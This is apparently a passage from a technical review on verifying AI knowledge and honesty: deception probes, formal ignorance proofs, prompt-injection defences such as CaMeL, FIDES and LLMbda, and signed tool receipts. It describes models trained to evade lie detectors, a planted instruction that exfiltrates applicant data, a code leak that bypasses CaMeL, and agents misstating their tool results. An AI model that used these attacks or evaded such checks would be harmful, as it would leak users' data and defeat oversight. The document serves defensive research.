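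The most favourable recent results come from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes can effectively detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. In one test, the researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the model gives the same answer every time. They then offer a hint that leads the model to change its answer, and ask it whether it would have answered the same way without the hint.

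The ten earlier answers show that "yes" is false, which nobody could settle from that conversation alone. They are good evidence of what the model would have said, but weaker evidence that it is lying, because a model may not know what it would have answered in another conversation.

A model can also learn to evade a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds, and a model trained to defeat that method. The paper recommends using the method alongside other checks.

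### Using a probe in a proof

Suppose a probe sets a variable t_p to 1 whenever it finds that a system believes p. We could then give a model checker the formula

assert(p) ⇒ t_p

If the checker verifies this, we have learned something about the probe's output. To conclude that the system is strictly honest, so that assert(p) ⇒ B p, we also need

(assert(p) ∧ t_p) ⇒ B p

at every point. In other words, the probe must never credit the system with a belief that it lacks when it makes an assertion. Missing a real belief would only cause a false alarm.

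For lenient honesty, the probe must not miss any disbelief. We check assert(p) ⇒ ¬t_¬p, and need

(assert(p) ∧ B ¬p) ⇒ t_¬p

When checking honesty, a probe that wrongly indicates that a model disbelieves its own statement causes only a false alarm. A designer could therefore tune the probe to favor this error, much as analysts of secrecy deliberately overestimate what an attacker knows.

Establishing either condition requires first defining B p independently of the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are a start. Their standard of use is especially important, because a probe might otherwise detect a value that the system computes but ignores. The condition also has to hold at every point of the model, because one lie that the probe misses makes the conclusion false. No test on a sample can show that it holds everywhere.

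We could settle for estimating the probability that an answer is a lie, but this requires knowing how often the system lies. The corrected Apollo probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. If 10% of a system's answers are lies, about 3% of the answers that the probe clears are lies. If half of its answers are lies, the figure is 21%. Both calculations assume that the probe works as well on this system as it did in the test, and the results on trained lies give little reason to expect that.

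Cooney and colleagues sketch what it would take to support a claim about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The argument would require tests on models that really hold the relevant beliefs. It would also require evidence that a model does not make its lies easier to detect when it recognises a test, and that the tests put at least as much pressure on the detector as the training of the most advanced models would. They do not expect anyone can currently make this argument with high confidence.

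## Which knowledge claims about AI systems can be checked now?

Nobody can yet reliably establish what a language model believes, but many useful claims about AI systems do not depend on belief. Some examples are:

| Claim | How to check it | Property |
|---|---|---|
| A negotiating model does not know the seller's lowest price | Compare everything the model receives when that price changes | Ignorance (of the model) |
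| Outsiders cannot learn a user's private data from an assistant's actions | Track where the data goes | Ignorance (of outsiders) |
| "I ran the tests" | Compare the claim with a log | Truthfulness |
| A loan score does not depend on the applicant's sex | Compare the network's outputs for both values | Ignorance (of anyone who sees the score) |

None of these methods checks honesty.

### What a model never receives

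Suppose a language model bargains for a buyer on an online platform. The seller has told the platform her *reserve price* r, the lowest price she will accept, and the platform must keep r secret from the model. The platform sends the model the buyer's instructions and the asking price. The platform answers every offer with "received" and shows the offers to the seller only after bidding closes.

We can show that the model does not know r without looking inside it. Take two runs that differ only in the reserve price, which is 80 in one and 90 in the other. The model's first input x1 is the same in both. Its first reply is

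y1 = f(x1, s)

where f is whatever function the model computes and s stands for the random choices it makes when picking words. We choose two runs with the same s, so y1 is also the same. The platform answers "received" in both runs, so the second input is the same, and so on for every later step. The model's local state never differs between the two runs, so it considers both prices possible.

This argument works for every function f, so it holds however capable the model is. It also lets us use the methods for checking ordinary programs on a program that calls a language model. We need the text of the platform's program, but we can treat the model as an unknown function whose reply is determined by its inputs and random choices.

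Now suppose a programmer makes the platform return an error for any offer below the reserve price. The model offers 85. If r is 80, the model reads "received", and if r is 90, it reads the error message. Its local state differs between the two runs, so it knows whether r is 80 or 90. If the reserve price could be any of 64 whole numbers, the model could find it in six offers by halving the range each time.

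The check fails even if this model would never think of making such offers, because ignorance has to hold for every f. The worst result is a false alarm, as it is when we overestimate an attacker's reasoning.

The argument also requires f to be the same function in both runs. Suppose the model's training data included a leaked email that mentioned the reserve price. If the price had been different, the email would have been too, and the model's weights might have been as well. We therefore have to count the training data, or the resulting weights, as part of the local state. The model may then know r even though the platform never sent it.

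The seller can avoid this problem by picking her reserve price at random after training ends. Picking it after training is not enough on its own, because if she always sets it 10% below the asking price and the training data revealed this habit, the model can infer the reserve price from the asking price. Search tools and memory from earlier conversations can also reveal the reserve price, so they belong in the local state too.

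### When the model needs the secret

An assistant that manages someone's email has to read private data, so we cannot guarantee that it doesn't know that data, but we can ask what outsiders learn from its actions. Training the assistant to keep secrets is not enough. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's harmless outputs carry some information about a secret in its input, even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it.

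Outsiders can also try *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in an email or web page, hoping a model will follow them as if they came from its user. Some developers therefore use ordinary software around the model to limit what can happen.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is a prominent example. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, it uses two language models. The planner sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The second model reads emails and other untrusted text, but cannot use any tools. If the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, the planner might write:

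```
email   := get_last_email()
address := second_model("find Bob's address", email)
send_email(address, "See you tomorrow")
```

This relies on the same argument as the negotiation. The planner never receives the email, so it writes the same program whatever the email contains. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step that forwards the user's files, but it can still cause the second model to return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. For example, the policy can require the user's approval before anything is sent to an unknown address.

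These restrictions stop attacks but also prevent the assistant from completing many tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants work with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks without its policy checks and 37.5% with them.

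*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's protection can also fail when several assistants work together. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. One assistant gets the details from a database that contains a planted instruction. A second assistant puts the summary into its request to a third, which sends messages. The third assistant's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it reads the planted instruction and also emails the summary to the attacker.

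Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having assistants send untrusted data separately from instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each assistant and 0.0% with the fix.

Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect in this way, because the planner never sees the screens it has to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternative steps in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker cannot add steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice can still lead the assistant to click a malicious advertisement.

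### Labelling data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, labels data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the labels combine. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. It also hides untrusted text from the planner behind placeholders. If the planner only needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, so that it can't contain an instruction.

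Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking of this kind can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which they define by what an observer can rule out. Let d0 be the data at the start and let g be the effect of the assistant's actions on the data. We write d =_L d0 if d and d0 have the same public part. After the actions, the observer considers possible every d in the set

{d : d =_L d0 and g(d) =_L g(d0)}

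Explicit secrecy requires this set to contain every d with d =_L d0, so the observer cannot rule out anything that was possible before.

This is close to the usual definition of knowledge, but it compares only runs in which the assistant takes the same actions, because g stays fixed. Suppose an assistant reads a private email and adds an event to a public calendar only if the email asks for a meeting. Anyone who sees the calendar learns whether the email asked for one, but explicit secrecy does not cover this leak. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because a rule that also covered such leaks would stop an assistant from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading private data.

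In their AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected assistant. None succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on, once they had excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each assistant completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Unprotected assistant | Same assistant with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
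|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (including email) | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four groups, compared with 84% for the unprotected assistant. Some of this loss comes from GPT-4o's difficulty with placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Other failures are unavoidable under the policy. For example, FIDES blocks a payment when the instructions come from an untrusted file, even if the user asked the assistant to follow them.

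### Guarantees that hold for any model

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for assistants that labels every value. They used the proof checker Lean to prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, whatever language model it calls. If the program always finishes, its public results have the same probabilities whatever the secret data are. If it sometimes fails to finish, the probabilities can differ, but by no more than the average chance of not finishing.

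They also found two leaks in CaMeL. The first works like this:

```
rich := true
tmp := true
if balance > limit then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

When a program changes a variable because of a test on secret data, CaMeL marks that variable as secret. If the balance is above the limit, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and public, and CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is below the limit, the fourth line sets `rich` to false and no email goes out. The attacker can tell whether the user is rich by whether the email arrives.

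CaMeL misses this leak because it tracks only the current execution, while the attacker learns from the absence of an assignment that would have happened in the other execution. LLMbda prevents such leaks by stopping a program when a secret determines whether the program changes something public.

The second leak resembles the platform's error message. CaMeL's policy can block or allow an action depending on a secret, and CaMeL lets the planner retry after a failure. Each attempt can reveal another bit, and CaMeL does not track information through these retries.

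An assistant that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, although this figure is imprecise because there are only 16 different tasks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the assistant to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had changed the file. The assistant can do such tasks only if its plan marks the file's contents as trusted, and the labels then no longer help.

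Noninterference is too strict when an assistant is supposed to reveal something. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and compares it with a reference assistant that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real assistant is *relatively secure* if anything an attacker can learn from it, they could also learn from the reference assistant.

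Suppose an attacker emails an assistant "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys. The attacker gains nothing, because a genuine meeting request would also have produced the calendar. But if the email says "also include the reset code", an assistant that obeys reveals something the reference assistant never would. The task therefore determines what outsiders may learn, so nobody has to list that separately.

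Using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL, Dongol proves that it is enough to permanently remove every tool an injected instruction could use, no later than when the assistant first reads untrusted text. The theorem covers every plan, but only for models in which each injected instruction causes a single tool call and a secret does not influence when the model obeys.

The result also depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction tells the assistant to send a private text s first. The software blocks this unless s is identical to the approved reply. The attacker receives one copy of the reply either way, but one step earlier if the texts match. An attacker who can time the messages therefore learns whether s equals the reply.

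### Comparing what an agent says with what it did

Checking ignorance requires comparing runs, but many requirements for AI agents can be checked on a single run, such as the requirement that an agent log in before it reads any data. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies relevant to such requirements. It represents an agent's plan as a sequence of actions π = (a1, …, an), and π ⊨ φ means that the plan satisfies φ, a formula about time. Once someone has translated a requirement into φ, software can check the plan before or during execution and block actions that violate φ. *SPA* (2026) makes checking before execution easier by having the model write its plans in a language with only a few types of step.

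Dantas and colleagues consider the translation the main obstacle. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal language correctly only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Blocking unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that agents will complete tasks safely and correctly. In one study, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still did so on fewer than 5% of tasks, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

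If software records an agent's actions, we can also check what the agent says about them. Suppose the software that executes an agent's tool calls sets the variable ran to 1 when it runs the tests. A report that the agent ran them is truthful if

assert("I ran the tests") ⇒ ran = 1

A programmer chose this variable and knows what it means, which is not the case for a model's beliefs. But the agent must not be able to edit the log.

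*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system built on this idea. Whenever an agent uses a tool, NabaOS creates a receipt that records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some facts from the output. It signs the receipt with a key that the language model does not have. The model must cite a receipt for each of its claims, and NabaOS checks the claim against that receipt. If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, NabaOS flags the claim.

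Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed replies, of which 1,200 contained an inserted error. There were equally many errors of each type:

| Error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Citing a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claiming that a search found nothing when it found something | 91.3% |
| Misstating a fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Misstating the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presenting an inference as something the tool reported | 82.3% |
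| Citing a web page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These rates average 87%, although Basu reports 91% overall. Each check took less than 15 milliseconds. NabaOS also flagged 4% of the correct replies. If 5% of an agent's replies contained an error and NabaOS caught 91% of those, about 54% of the flagged replies would be wrong. Real errors may also be harder to detect than inserted ones.

A receipt shows what a tool returned, not whether the tool was right. It can support the claim "the tests passed" even if the code has a bug that the tests miss. Like any check of truthfulness, it also can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

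The conversation can also serve as a record. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to add each statement to a map of which claims depend on which. When someone withdraws an assumption, a program follows the links and flags every conclusion that relied on it. The program can do this quickly and reliably, but the language model may have misinterpreted the conversation when it built the map. The check also doesn't establish truthfulness, because a claim can rest on a false assumption that nobody has withdrawn.

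### Looking inside a small network

If a network is small enough, we can analyse the function it computes instead of treating it as unknown. Suppose a network f scores loan applications from the applicant's savings s and sex g, which is 0 or 1. The score does not depend on sex if

f(s, 0) = f(s, 1) for every permitted s

To check this, a solver can take two copies of the network, give them the same s but different values of g, and search for a case where the scores differ. Suppose the network computes

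f(s, g) = ReLU(s + g) + ReLU(s − g)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If s is at least 1, neither term is negative, so g cancels out and the score is 2s. If s is 0.5, the score is 1 for g = 0 and 1.5 for g = 1. The requirement therefore holds only if every applicant has savings of at least 1.

When s is at least 1, the score does not depend on the applicant's sex, but a probe could still detect the applicant's sex because the two hidden values differ by 2g.

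Someone who knows an applicant's savings learns nothing more about the applicant's sex from the score. But if women in the area have lower savings on average, low savings are evidence that the applicant is a woman, and so is a low score, even if the network never receives g.

The same approach can work for an agent whose decisions come from a small neural network. The network specifies exactly how the agent chooses its actions, so if someone also models the agent's surroundings, a model checker can generate the runs as it would for a protocol. The checker can then check what the agent knows, but not what the agent believes.

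Network size is the main obstacle. Each ReLU can be in one of two states, so a network with 50 of them can have up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the number they must check still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

Checking a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is harder still. He and colleagues cite a proof that, even for a simplified kind of transformer, deciding whether it accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The check on the negotiating platform avoids this difficulty because the work it requires depends on the platform's code, not the size of the model.
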